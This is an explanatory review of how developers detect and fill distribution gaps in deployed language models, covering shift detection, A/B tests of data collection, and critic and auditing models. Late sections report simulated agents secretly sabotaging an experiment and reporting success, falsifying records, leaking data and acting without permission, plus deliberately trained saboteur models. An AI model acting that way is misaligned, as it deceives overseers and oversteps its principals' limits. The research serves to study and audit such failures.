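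Models trained on older prompts lost only modestly more often than they won, 44% to 37%, though the gap tended to grow as the data got older. User groups had the smallest measured shift of the three categories, but models trained on a different user group lost almost as often as those trained on a different location, so a MAUVE score can't be converted into an expected loss in performance. The score was more informative within a category. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the Tokyo-trained model lost 77% of its comparisons on California prompts, below the 88% average.

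Part of the large effect may come from near-copies. Seegmiller and Preum kept the rival model's training prompts out of the test, but the same person could have written prompts in both sets, and heavy users often sent variations of one template. The differences between locations may partly reflect language, since one of the supposedly English prompts from Paris is in French. The study also gives no loss rate for two models trained on different random samples, which would show how much of the result comes from the comparison method. Its evidence that prompts differ between groups of users is therefore stronger than its estimate of how much the difference harms a model.

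### Traffic that developers may not train on

Everyone in WildChat agreed to share their conversations, but many customers of commercial models do not. Under the consumer terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, people on its free and paid individual plans choose whether Anthropic may train on their chats. The terms do not cover its business plans or its API, which other companies use to build products on the model. OpenAI also excludes business and API data from training by default and lets individuals opt out.

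Businesses and consumers use models differently. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that about 77% of API use delegated whole tasks to the model, compared with about half on its chat service. Computing and mathematical work made up 44% of API use and 36% of chats. A training set of only consumer chats would therefore contain too little of the work that people delegate most completely. Less is known about individuals who opt out of having their chats used for training. OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT use excluded them.

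If the developer can't sample the excluded traffic, the comparison can give only a range for each category's share of all traffic. Suppose 40% of traffic is excluded and migrations make up 9% of the rest. Migrations could then be anywhere from 5.4% of all traffic, if the excluded customers never do them, to 45.4%, if those customers do nothing else. A contract that forbids training may still allow the developer to count broad categories of use, and even a rough count would narrow the range.

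### What a random sample misses

Even when all traffic is available, a random sample can miss rare regions of it. If a region receives 1 in 100,000 requests, a random sample of 100,000 requests has a 37% chance (0.99999^100,000) of including none from that region. In a product with ten million requests a day, that region receives 100 a day. The developer needs to sample about 300,000 requests to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

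By the rule of three, if a sample of n inputs contains no cases of some kind, their share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a share of p produces no cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An audit of 1,000 sessions that finds no overnight runs is thus compatible with a share of up to 0.3%. Similarly, if graders find no errors in 300 migrations, we can conclude only that the error rate on migrations is probably below 1%.

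The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the share of traffic in clusters absent from the sample, including clusters that nobody has thought to look for. The estimate is the number of clusters seen exactly once, divided by n. If 10,000 requests include 150 that are alone in their cluster, about 1.5% of traffic belongs to clusters that the sample missed. This works because a request picked at random from the sample has a 150 in 10,000 chance of being the only one in its cluster, so the other requests would have missed that cluster.

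The estimate gives the total share of the missing clusters, but not their number or content. It also requires a clustering rule that allows new clusters, which k-means, a common method, does not, because it assigns every input to the nearest existing cluster. The sample must also be random. The assistant's training records don't meet this requirement because the pipeline that collected them excludes overnight runs. Applied to those records, the formula would estimate how much new material the same pipeline would bring in, which would not include any overnight runs.

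### Choosing data to fill the gaps

Once a developer knows which clusters are short of data, they can add examples to them. *COMPASS* (Flynn, 2026) does this for multilingual models. It trains a small add-on for each language, using data from that language and examples from others. It clusters all the data by meaning and weights each cluster by the number of expected-use examples divided by one more than the number of training examples. A cluster with 30 expected-use examples and 9 training examples gets a weight of 3, and a cluster with no expected use gets 0. COMPASS takes examples from other languages in proportion to these weights, starting with typical examples and gradually moving towards borderline ones.

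The table gives average scores on Global MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 42 languages.

| Training data | Phi-4-Mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.5 | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Target language only | 44.7 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| Plus random examples from other languages | 44.9 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Plus examples chosen by COMPASS | 52.4 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
| All languages, all data | 38.8 | 43.8 | 48.0 |

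The same number of borrowed examples helped far more when COMPASS chose them. Training on all the data made all three models worse than no training. Japanese scores were highest when the borrowed data equaled 20% of the Japanese data, but at 200% they were 13% lower than with Japanese data alone.

Flynn had no live traffic, so he or she estimated expected use from the benchmark's development questions and measured performance on its test questions. The results show that matching the data to a known target works well, but not whether a developer can know the target. The Global MMLU development set has 285 questions per language, so by the rule of three, a kind of question that makes up as much as about 1% of real use could be absent from it. COMPASS would then give its cluster a weight of zero.

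A continual version updates the add-on when the cluster shares in recent traffic differ enough from those at the last update. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. If all overnight runs vanished from the assistant's traffic, the divergence would be only about 0.005. To limit forgetting, the method also replays typical examples from the densest old clusters. In a simulated change of exam subjects, the method preserved more of the model's earlier ability than plain fine-tuning did. However, this replay protects rare regions the least.

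### Accepting an update only if it helps

Saeed and colleagues compare models before and after an update instead of comparing data. When labelled examples of a new kind of work arrive, their method, SHIFT-JEV, trains a candidate model on them and on stored examples of earlier work. It accepts the candidate only if a statistical test shows that the candidate beats the current model on 80 held-out examples of the new work, and accuracy on stored examples of the old work falls by no more than five points.

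The test used a sequence of four stages, one of which contained nothing new. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, SHIFT-JEV ended with an average accuracy of 70.5%, against 66.3% to 68.1% for five other methods, and it rejected the update from the stage with nothing new in all three runs. Most of the gain came from the way it trained, since the average was still 69.3% without the check.

With a model of 4 billion parameters, SHIFT-JEV finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the other methods because it rejected a useful update on financial news in every run. The candidates had gained 2.5 to 7.5 points, too little for 80 examples to confirm. For example, if the candidate and the current model disagree on ten of the 80 and the candidate is right on seven of those, it gains five points. But two equally good models would produce a result at least that favourable 17% of the time, which is above SHIFT-JEV's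 limit of 10%.

Frequent updates would make both thresholds harder to justify. At Composer's rate of nearly five updates a day, a 10% chance of accepting a useless candidate would mean accepting one about every two days, and each could lower performance on older work by up to five points. The five-point limit also applies to an average, so it would allow the harmful update from the first section, which lowered success across all traffic by only 1.3 points. A developer who wants to protect overnight runs needs a separate limit for them and enough stored examples to enforce it.

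### Differences that comparisons of inputs cannot detect

The developer has to compare outcomes as well as inputs to detect a change in the right answer, such as the one caused by the new database release described earlier. For example, the developer can grade audit samples from two different months and run the classifier test on the requests paired with their grades. If migrations that used to succeed now fail, the classifier can learn to tell the months apart.

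Comparing embeddings can also miss some regions because their embeddings are almost the same as those of other work. Rabanser and colleagues note that inputs can change without changing their compressed representation, though they expect this to be rare unless someone is trying to evade detection. It may be more common when two requests differ in their consequences. For example, "Run this migration" reads the same whether the database is a test copy or holds a bank's live records. Embeddings can also be poor for some languages. COMPASS selected Malagasy examples for many unrelated languages, probably because the embedding model represented Malagasy badly.

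Distance from familiar data is a weak guide to errors. When Saeed and colleagues used distance alone to predict which answers would be wrong, the predictions were little or no better than chance. Some exam questions looked like the ordinary data, but the model got them wrong with high confidence.

Finally, every sample comes from the past, so it can't include customers who sign up later. In WildChat, prompts differed more from the training data as the time between them grew. Repeated comparisons can find such changes soon after they begin, but a reference that is updated too often can hide gradual ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares a moving window of recent embeddings with a fixed reference. If a developer instead compared each five-hour cycle only with the one before, a region that shrank by 1% per cycle would never stand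 out, even though it would lose 63% of its share in three weeks.

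## Randomised tests of data collection

A statistical comparison can show that overnight runs are missing from the training data, but not how much adding them would improve the model's performance on such runs. An A/B test can measure this if it compares two ways of collecting data. The usual A/B test compares two finished models. If both learned from the same incomplete data, they may share a weakness, and the test won't reveal it.

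### Comparing two collection rules

The developer randomly assigns each user to one of two arms, which differ only in the rule that decides which interactions enter the training data. The developer then trains a separate copy of the model on each arm's data, starting both copies from the same version and using the same reward and number of updates. Finally, the developer runs both copies on one audit sample, preferably from users whose data trained neither copy, and compares their results region by region.

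For the invented coding assistant, one arm would keep the current pipeline and the other would also log 60% of overnight runs. From 10,000 sessions each, the arms would yield 5,580 and 5,640 training records, and the extra 60 would all be overnight runs. If the copy trained with them succeeds at 50% of the overnight runs in the audit sample, compared with 30% for the other copy, and both do equally well on edits and migrations, the developer can estimate that the logging raises success on overnight runs by 20 percentage points. Those 60 records may be unusually informative. Jackson and colleagues expect longer background tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because the user judges a complete outcome.

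To run both copies on a past task, the developer needs the user's files as they were at the time, and nobody is there to answer the model's questions. If rerunning past tasks is impractical, the developer can randomly assign new requests to the two copies and grade a random sample of each copy's work.

A developer can test some collection rules without randomly assigning users. Logging by itself doesn't change what users see, so the developer could log everyone's overnight runs and train one copy of the model with them and one without. This takes fewer resources than a randomised test, and both copies learn from the same edits and migrations. Random assignment is necessary when a rule changes what users do, as a new consent screen or a request for feedback might. It is also necessary when each copy goes on to serve the users it learns from, because a copy's performance influences which tasks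 they bring to it.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest precedent, a test of random exploration on a video platform with billions of users. The researchers ran two experiments side by side, using 5% of traffic. In the data-collection experiment, one arm received ordinary recommendations, while in the other the system sometimes recommended videos for which its predictions were uncertain. The researchers logged each arm separately and trained a model on each log. In the second experiment, they ran both models in the same ordinary recommender, without exploration, so that any difference came from the data. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

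### Interference through shared training data

Companies commonly train both arms of an A/B test on one pooled log. Each model then learns from data the other produced, which breaks a basic assumption of A/B tests, that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which arm other users are in. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

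In their simplest model, the benefit of training data grows in proportion to the number of users who supply it. Suppose the coding assistant succeeds at 30% of overnight runs if it trains on none of them, and at 70% if it trains on those of all users. With half the users in each arm, the model gives these results:

| Design | Success without the new logging | Success with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
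| Each rule applied to all users | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Test with pooled training data | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Test with separate training data | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

With pooled data, the two copies have the same training set, so the test shows no benefit from a rule that adds 40 points. Training the copies separately shows half the benefit, because only half the users supply overnight runs. In practice, learning usually slows as data accumulate, so half the data would probably bring more than half the gain.

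Brennan and colleagues also found signs of such a leak in a real recommender system. The test assigned whole countries to treatment or control, and users in the treated countries received more newly published content. Users in the control countries then watched more of it too, especially where their tastes overlapped most with those in treated countries. Among the treated countries, the amount of overlap made almost no difference, so the influence seems to have run mostly from treated to control countries. The researchers acknowledge that their before-and-after analysis is not rigorous proof. In the worst cases in their simulations, where they knew the true answer, sharing data exaggerated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly ten times.

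When algorithms share data during a test, the worse one can look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied algorithms that repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. When it runs alone, an unlucky start can leave it stuck on a bad option, so its expected loss grows in proportion to time. If it shares data with an algorithm that tries all the options, it learns from those trials which option is best, and its expected total loss stays below a fixed limit. The exploring algorithm looks worse because it takes the losses from trying bad options. A company that trusted the test would adopt the greedy algorithm and no longer have the exploration data that algorithm needs to perform well.

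The same could happen to a version of the coding assistant that attempts some migrations it would normally decline. Its failures would count against its own arm, while both copies would learn from the results. However, Li and colleagues prove for two common families of algorithm that sharing data leaves the ranking correct when an algorithm does worse because it explores too much.

They also propose a check that fits how companies usually release software. The developer increases the apparent winner's share of traffic in steps and tracks the average outcome across both arms. If the average falls, the winner may have been relying on data from the other arm.

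### The cost of separate training

A data-diverted design trains each model only on its own arm's data, which stops the leak but gives each model less to learn from. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) simulated a video platform that compared two ranking formulas, with 1.28 million users in each test. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos that users saw. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimates over 100 repetitions with equal arms.

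| Training data | Error, equal arms | Error, 20% of users in treatment | Spread, equal arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | +1.8 points | +1.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Separate | −0.3 points | −1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Weighted | +0.2 points | +0.2 points | 0.4 points |

With equal arms, separate training removed most of the error but made the estimates much noisier. With only a fifth of users in the treatment arm, its error was as large as that of pooling but in the opposite direction, because the two models had unequal amounts of data. Brennan and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by comparing two arms of equal size and leaving all other users on the current system, outside the comparison. Training a model on less data can also make its recommendations worse for users. In Si's simulation, the value of recommendations to treatment users fell by 0.1% with equal arms and by 0.5% when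 their arm had a fifth of the users.

Si's weighted method recovers much of the lost data. A classifier estimates the probability that each record came from the treatment arm, and the developer divides this by the treatment arm's share of users to get the record's weight in training the treatment model. The control model's weights are calculated in the same way. In the test of the coding assistant, edits are equally likely to come from either arm, so they get a weight of 1 and both copies can learn from all of them. Overnight runs can come only from the arm that logs them, so they get a weight of 2 for that arm's copy and 0 for the other. The 60 overnight runs then count as 120 among the records from 20,000 sessions, the same share as if everyone had the new rule, although the copy still has only 60 examples of them to learn from.

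Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tried a simpler compromise on a live advertising system. Their filter lets a model learn from the other model's records only when the two would have made similar decisions. They first gave one model all the traffic for two days, to serve as a reference free of interference. Its cost per click was 19.58 in local currency. The cost was about half that for the models trained on pooled logs (9.73) and separate logs (10.74), while one filtered version came very close to the reference (20.02). The aim was to match the reference, so a lower cost was not an improvement. The comparison lasted three days and covered one advertiser, and the 95% intervals were wide, for example 13 to 32 for the reference and 7 to 17 for separate training. The test shows that a developer can measure interference in production, but it is weak evidence about which method is best.

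Separate training also makes ordinary margins of error too small. Si ran tests in which both arms used the same formula, so the true difference was zero. With separate training, a standard significance test at the 5% level still found a difference in 60% to 94% of cases, depending on the outcome. The standard calculation treats each user as an independent observation, but the results for all users in an arm depend on one trained model, and two models can differ by chance even if the same rule collected their data.

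Suppose copies of the coding assistant trained under the same rule vary in their rate of bad behaviour with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Two such copies would differ by two points or more about 16% of the time, however many conversations the developer graded. With four copies per rule, the two rules' averages would differ by that much by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The developer would have to pay for eight training runs and either divide the users into eight groups or let copies share data. Repeating the training on the same data with different random seeds is cheaper, but it doesn't measure how much the results depend on which users happened to be in each arm.

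### How many conversations a test needs

A common standard for a test's sensitivity, used for example in *Fast A/B/n Testing* (2026), is the smallest difference that a two-sided 5% test detects with 80% probability. If a behaviour occurs at an average rate p and the arms differ by δ, the number of independent observations needed in each arm is about

16p(1 − p)/δ².

The measured rate in each arm has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the difference between the arms has variance 2p(1 − p)/n. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. Since 2 × 2.8² is about 16, n must be about 16p(1 − p) divided by the square of the true difference.

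Suppose an update raises the rate of bad behaviour in overnight runs from 2% to 4%. With p at 3% and δ at 2 points, the developer needs 1,164 overnight runs per arm. Overnight runs make up 1% of traffic, so each arm needs about 116,000 conversations in total. The overall rate, which was also 2%, rises by only 0.02 points, so a test that measures only that rate needs about 7.8 million conversations per arm. Splitting the results by region cuts the traffic needed by a factor of 67.

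Grading takes even less work, because the developer can pick overnight runs at random and grade only those. At ten minutes each, 2,328 runs would take about 390 hours to grade. If both copies attempt the same runs, differences in difficulty between runs matter less. For example, if only one copy behaves badly on 2.5% of the runs and only the other does on 0.5%, about 580 runs are enough, though graders must assess each run twice.

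The developer needs more runs when several come from the same user, because one user's runs tend to resemble each other. With 20 runs per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the developer needs 2.9 times as many, or about 3,400 per arm. If the developer also checks 50 regions and divides the 5% significance level by 50 to limit false alarms, the test needs about 2.2 times as many runs in each region.

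Detecting a very large effect takes far fewer runs. By the same formula, detecting a fall in success from 70% to 30% would take about 25 overnight runs per arm, although the formula is rough for such small samples. An audit of 1,000 sessions would still include only about ten overnight runs.

### Published tests of training data

Most published tests on language models randomise who uses the finished models, and few randomise how the developer collected the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, the researchers trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic, and compared them in an A/B test. Their tests usually give each arm 10% of traffic and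 measure the results over one week.

The copy trained on recent prompts did better on both of Meta's measures. "Breadth", the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the product, was 1.6% higher. "Depth", the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all, was 10.6% higher. Depth can also rise because casual users leave, but that probably doesn't explain this rise, since breadth rose too. The test is good evidence that the choice of prompts affected engagement. It doesn't show why, because the sets of prompts came from different periods and different models, and the users and topics may have changed in between.

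The Taobao test in *AIGQ* varied whether the model received daily updates, but not which interactions it learned from. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes a series of A/B tests, each of which measures the current version and collects the data to train the next. This uses traffic efficiently, but each test compares versions of the model, so it doesn't isolate the value of the data. A Facebook experiment in *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning* (2021) compared a code-completion model pretrained on records of past code changes with one that had no pretraining. It randomly assigned developers to the models and counted the suggestions they accepted each day.

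Two earlier studies randomised collection, but with paid workers instead of a model's users. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a tool for labelling hate speech and offensive language, and trained a model on the labels from each version. The models differed considerably in accuracy and predictions, so even the layout of a feedback form might change what a model learns.

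In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned some workers to write ordinary questions and others to write questions that a model would get wrong, with a bonus for each success. All groups worked from the same passages, and they matched the number of questions per passage in the training sets. They repeated each training experiment ten times. Collecting the data took seven months and cost about $50,000.

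Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions, but they usually did worse on a varied collection of 12 other data sets. For one model, the gain was 6 to 9 percentage points on three of the adversarial tests. A developer's conclusion about which collection method was better would therefore have depended on which tests they used.

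No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned a language model's users to two data collection rules, trained a copy of the model on each group's data, and compared the copies region by region. The evidence that such a test would work comes mostly from recommender systems, where the model picks from a list and users respond quickly. A coding assistant's tasks are longer and harder to grade, so the same test would cost more.

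### Harms that a test can miss

Even a well-designed test can't measure very rare events. Suppose an update doubles the rate at which overnight runs destroy data, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Detecting the increase would take about 240,000 overnight runs per arm, or 24 million conversations. The developer can instead count a more common warning sign, such as a run that changes a live database without making a backup. If that happens in 2% of runs and the update doubles the rate, 1,164 runs per arm are enough. The developer has to show separately that the warning sign predicts the harm.

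Harms that develop slowly can appear after the test ends. A one-week test would have missed most of the growth that Su and colleagues observed over three months, and it would miss a faulty migration that first shows up in a monthly report. Running the test for longer means maintaining two training pipelines and leaving some users with the worse copy. At Composer's rate of an update every five hours, a three-month test would require more than 400 updates to each copy. An easier option is to end the test on time and grade a sample of its migrations again a month later. This requires the developer to record which copy did each migration and get permission to return to the customer's data.

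A larger sample does not help if the outcome measure misses the same problems as the reward, as happened when OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its A/B test. Meta's twelfth character model shows the benefit of measuring something else. On user traffic, Nie and colleagues' reward model scored the new version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but in the A/B test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On internal traffic, the reward model had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, an early warning that training had overfitted to the reward. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

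Engagement can also mislead, since people may keep talking to a model that flatters them. A better safeguard is an audit in which graders check the work itself against criteria that are not part of the reward. Audits are harder to arrange, because someone who grades a database migration, for example, has to understand databases and may need to see confidential data.

The results apply only to the users in the experiment. If banks forbid training on their data, a test of collection rules can't include their records in either arm. If the contract allows it, the developer may still be able to give each bank one of the two finished copies at random and count failures or reversed migrations. Assigning whole banks is better than assigning individual engineers, because colleagues work on the same databases and one engineer's faulty migration can spoil another's results. But this leaves few independent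 observations. With 40 banks, the margin of error depends more on the differences between banks than on the thousands of migrations they run.

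## Critic models that search for missing situations

Randomised tests and audit samples include only situations users bring to the model while the developer is measuring. They find common gaps well but miss rare ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model can answer billions a day. A critic model can write tasks that no sample contains yet, such as the first task from a hospital that will start using the model next month.

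### The search loop

The developer gives the critic a description of the training data, such as a list of clusters and their shares. For the invented coding assistant, the list would contain many kinds of routine edit, a few kinds of database migration and no overnight runs. The critic then proposes plausible situations missing from the list, such as a migration that stops halfway while customers are still placing orders. The developer runs the assistant on several versions of each situation, and a grader, often another model, checks the work.

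The developer also has to estimate how often each situation will arise. Suppose the assistant handles ten million sessions a day, 1 in 100,000 involves an interrupted migration, and the assistant mishandles 20% of those. That means 100 interrupted migrations and 20 failures a day. A situation that arises once a year can wait even if the assistant always fails in it, unless the harm would be far greater. The developer then adds graded examples to the training data, retrains the assistant and runs the critic again, because the new version may fail in different places.

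A failure doesn't prove a distribution gap. The assistant may mishandle interrupted migrations because its training data lack them, or because they are hard. The developer can search the training records to see whether such migrations are missing. To find out whether their absence caused the failures, the developer has to retrain with the missing examples and compare the results.

### Grouping errors into regions

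One failed migration could be a fluke, so many methods look for groups of related errors. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. A language model describes the skill that each question needs. A clustering algorithm then divides the questions into groups with similar descriptions and keeps dividing those groups until each contains a single question. A language model names every group, giving a tree of skills from broad to narrow.

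The program then works down the tree. It reports a group as a weakness if the model's accuracy there is significantly below a chosen threshold and the same is true of every subgroup with enough questions. The second condition prevents it from reporting "database work" when the model fails only at migrations. On a benchmark of maths problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those on geometry that needs trigonometry. Training data aimed at the weaknesses that EvalTree found raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as data aimed at a generic skill.

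The test can miss weaknesses in small groups. With a threshold of 70%, ten successes in 20 migrations would count as a weakness, because an assistant that really succeeds 70% of the time would do that badly or worse in only 4.8% of samples. Five successes in ten would not count, because that would happen in 15% of samples. A large tree will also produce some false weaknesses, because Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of groups they test. They leave it to the developer to allow for this when setting the threshold.

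*HiBug2* (2025), which covers model errors on images, distinguishes two ways to group them. Some methods cluster the errors and then describe each cluster, while others tag every input first and then group by tag. Tags give groups that are easier to interpret, but just 20 yes-or-no tags produce more than a million combinations. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) uses active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples a person should label, to reduce the work of sorting scattered error reports.

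All these methods need test inputs. If a developer's test set has no overnight runs, the groups of errors found in it won't include any.

### Searches rewarded for novelty

A critic can write the missing test inputs itself. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two search strategies. It explores by clustering the questions it has already tried, showing a question-writing model a typical one from each cluster, and asking for a question on a different topic. It refines by changing details, such as names, in an earlier question, which helps to establish how far a weakness extends. The question writer can search the web and run code to check its answers, so that fewer faulty questions count as failures of the model being tested.

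The search also has to decide which earlier question to build on. It gives each candidate a score of

failure rate + β√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has built on that candidate, N is the number of times it has built on the candidate's parent, and β sets the value of exploration. Suppose N is 100 and β is 0.5. A candidate that led to 20 failures in 40 attempts scores 0.67, and one that led to a single failure in four attempts scores 0.79. The search picks the second, although its failure rate is half as high, because four attempts reveal little about it.

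When the search started from a set of exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the questions the search generated, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B failed 86%. The search looks for questions that cause failures, so these rates don't measure how often users would encounter errors. Huang and colleagues then group the failures by topic and kind of mistake. They compare cases at the edge of each group with similar questions that the model answered correctly, so that the group's description isn't too broad.

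ProbeLLM looks for questions that differ from its earlier questions, not from the training data. To find distribution gaps, a developer could show the question writer typical training records instead. The method also needs answers that a program can verify, so it would suit a database migration, where a program can compare the tables before and after, better than advice about whether to migrate.

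### Auditing agents that simulate a deployment

Some failures appear only over a long piece of work. To look for them, a critic called an auditing agent simulates the whole setting. In Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing agent, an auditor model receives a short description of a situation. It then writes the instructions for the model under test, plays the people that model deals with and makes up the results of its tool calls. A judge model scores the transcript. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder for the model to recognise.

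In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for serious misconduct by models acting as agents. They wrote scenarios in which a failure would matter, read the transcripts and refined the scenarios that produced interesting behaviour. All the incidents took place in simulation.

In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so that it had no effect, reported success, and admitted the change only when a colleague asked directly. In another, a founder who is closing his company wants help with records that would reveal a payment to himself. In a third, the model believes its employer is publishing a misleading safety result, and managers have told it to drop the matter. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model, and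 GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes.

| Behaviour counted | Models tested | Highest rate | Models with no cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly changing the experiment | 12 | 11 of 20 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10 |
| Altering records to protect the founder | 13 | 20 of 20 (DeepSeek V4) | 2 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | 13 | 3 of 20 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 6 |

The study is good evidence that these behaviours can recur, but weak evidence about which model is safest. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%. Lynch and colleagues also refined their scenarios against particular models, so a low rate for another model may mean only that they didn't find the version that would affect it. The table counts only direct disclosures, so it leaves out what Claude Opus 4.5 did in the third scenario, where it gave a hesitant employee evidence and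 wording for raising the matter outside the company. The researchers had no reliable automated judge for this kind of coaching.

The same model could also fail in opposite ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the founder hide the payment, sometimes refused, and sometimes warned investors from his laptop without permission. Adding training examples that only penalised the cover-up might make the unauthorised warnings more common. The study also does not link any failure to missing training data, which would require access to each developer's records and a retraining experiment.

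### Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from a small number of tests. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model's response shows a particular bad behaviour, even if p is one in a million. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p. As the number of queries n grows, the highest p tends to rise, with log(−log p) falling in a straight line as log n increases. They fit this line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to larger n.

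Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth riskiest has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has a p of 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in n has shrunk the exponent from −6 to −4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a p of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a p of about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also show that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is very risky.

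Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any responses. For a coding agent, the developer would have to repeat whole runs many times. The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later use. A forecast based on 1,000 routine edits therefore does not apply to overnight runs, and one based on a critic's tasks applies only to similar tasks. To estimate how often those tasks will arise, the developer still needs traffic counts or a judgement about future customers.

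Studying a rare failure requires examples of it. If it occurs once in 100,000 responses, collecting 50 examples takes about five million responses. A developer can get examples faster by instructing the model to misbehave, but those examples may not resemble the failures the model produces by itself. To measure the difference, *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a small model to generate 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts and picked out those with simple features, such as a profanity or a Chinese character. It then tested how closely methods that use less compute could reproduce these natural examples.

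No method was accurate with few model runs. Methods based on instructions improved little after about 100,000 runs, and fine-tuning on natural examples needed about a million to match them. A developer who trains a model only on failures elicited by a critic may therefore be correcting failures that differ from those in real use.

### Can a model recognise the situations in which it fails?

In an online discussion, Paul Christiano gave a reason for optimism about unpredictable inputs. He argued that if a model fails malignly on some input but not on its training distribution, it must be able to tell the two apart. Failing malignly means competently doing something harmful rather than making a mistake. The difficult inputs are then those that are easy for the model to recognise but hard for a critic to generate. He imagined a model that becomes dangerous only when it receives an order with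 the Pope's valid signature. The model can check the signature, but a critic can't test for the failure because it can't forge one.

The argument does not cover ordinary mistakes, which Christiano did not expect to prevent in general. When a new database release makes a once-safe command dangerous, the hypothetical assistant writes the same command as before, so it can fail without detecting any difference. Many failures caused by distribution gaps are probably of this kind.

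Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the malign case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's internal work but behave normally on other tasks. The models learned the distinction imperfectly, and some sabotage spread to unrelated coding work in a similar format. Petri still generated tasks that triggered the sabotage, so a situation that a model can recognise is not always hard to generate.

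For situations that a critic cannot generate, Christiano suggested looking inside the model for the check that detects them and finding out what the model would do if the check passed. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops a related idea of his, in which the critic only has to describe a situation instead of constructing it. It must be easy for the critic to find a description under which a bad model misbehaves, and easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably under every description. These requirements can conflict because loose descriptions help the critic but may include impossible situations in which even a good model would appear to fail.

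Another participant in the discussion replied that if the safeguard covers only some inputs, the developer has to predict which inputs will arrive after the next update. With online training, the developer still has to make this prediction, but only hours or days ahead.

### Validating a critic

A developer can measure a critic's reliability by creating gaps on purpose. The developer removes a region from the training data, trains a copy of the model on the rest, and asks the critic to find what is missing. The critic also examines copies trained on the full data, to show how often it reports a gap that isn't there.

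Suppose the developer trains 20 copies of the coding assistant, each with a different region of the training data removed, and 20 with nothing removed. The critic identifies the missing region in 12 of the first group and reports a false gap in five of the second, so its detection rate is 60% and its false-alarm rate is 25%. If one in ten real models had such a gap, only about 21% of the models the critic flagged would have one. The developer can quickly dismiss a false alarm about missing data by counting the relevant training records, but false alarms about bad behaviour take longer to investigate.

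Most published validations add a flaw instead of removing data. Zeng and colleagues made up test results for an imaginary model with chosen weaknesses and checked whether EvalTree recovered those weaknesses. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

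| Investigator's tools | Attempts with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri's default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Chat plus the best tool, which generates many varied prompts | 58.0% |

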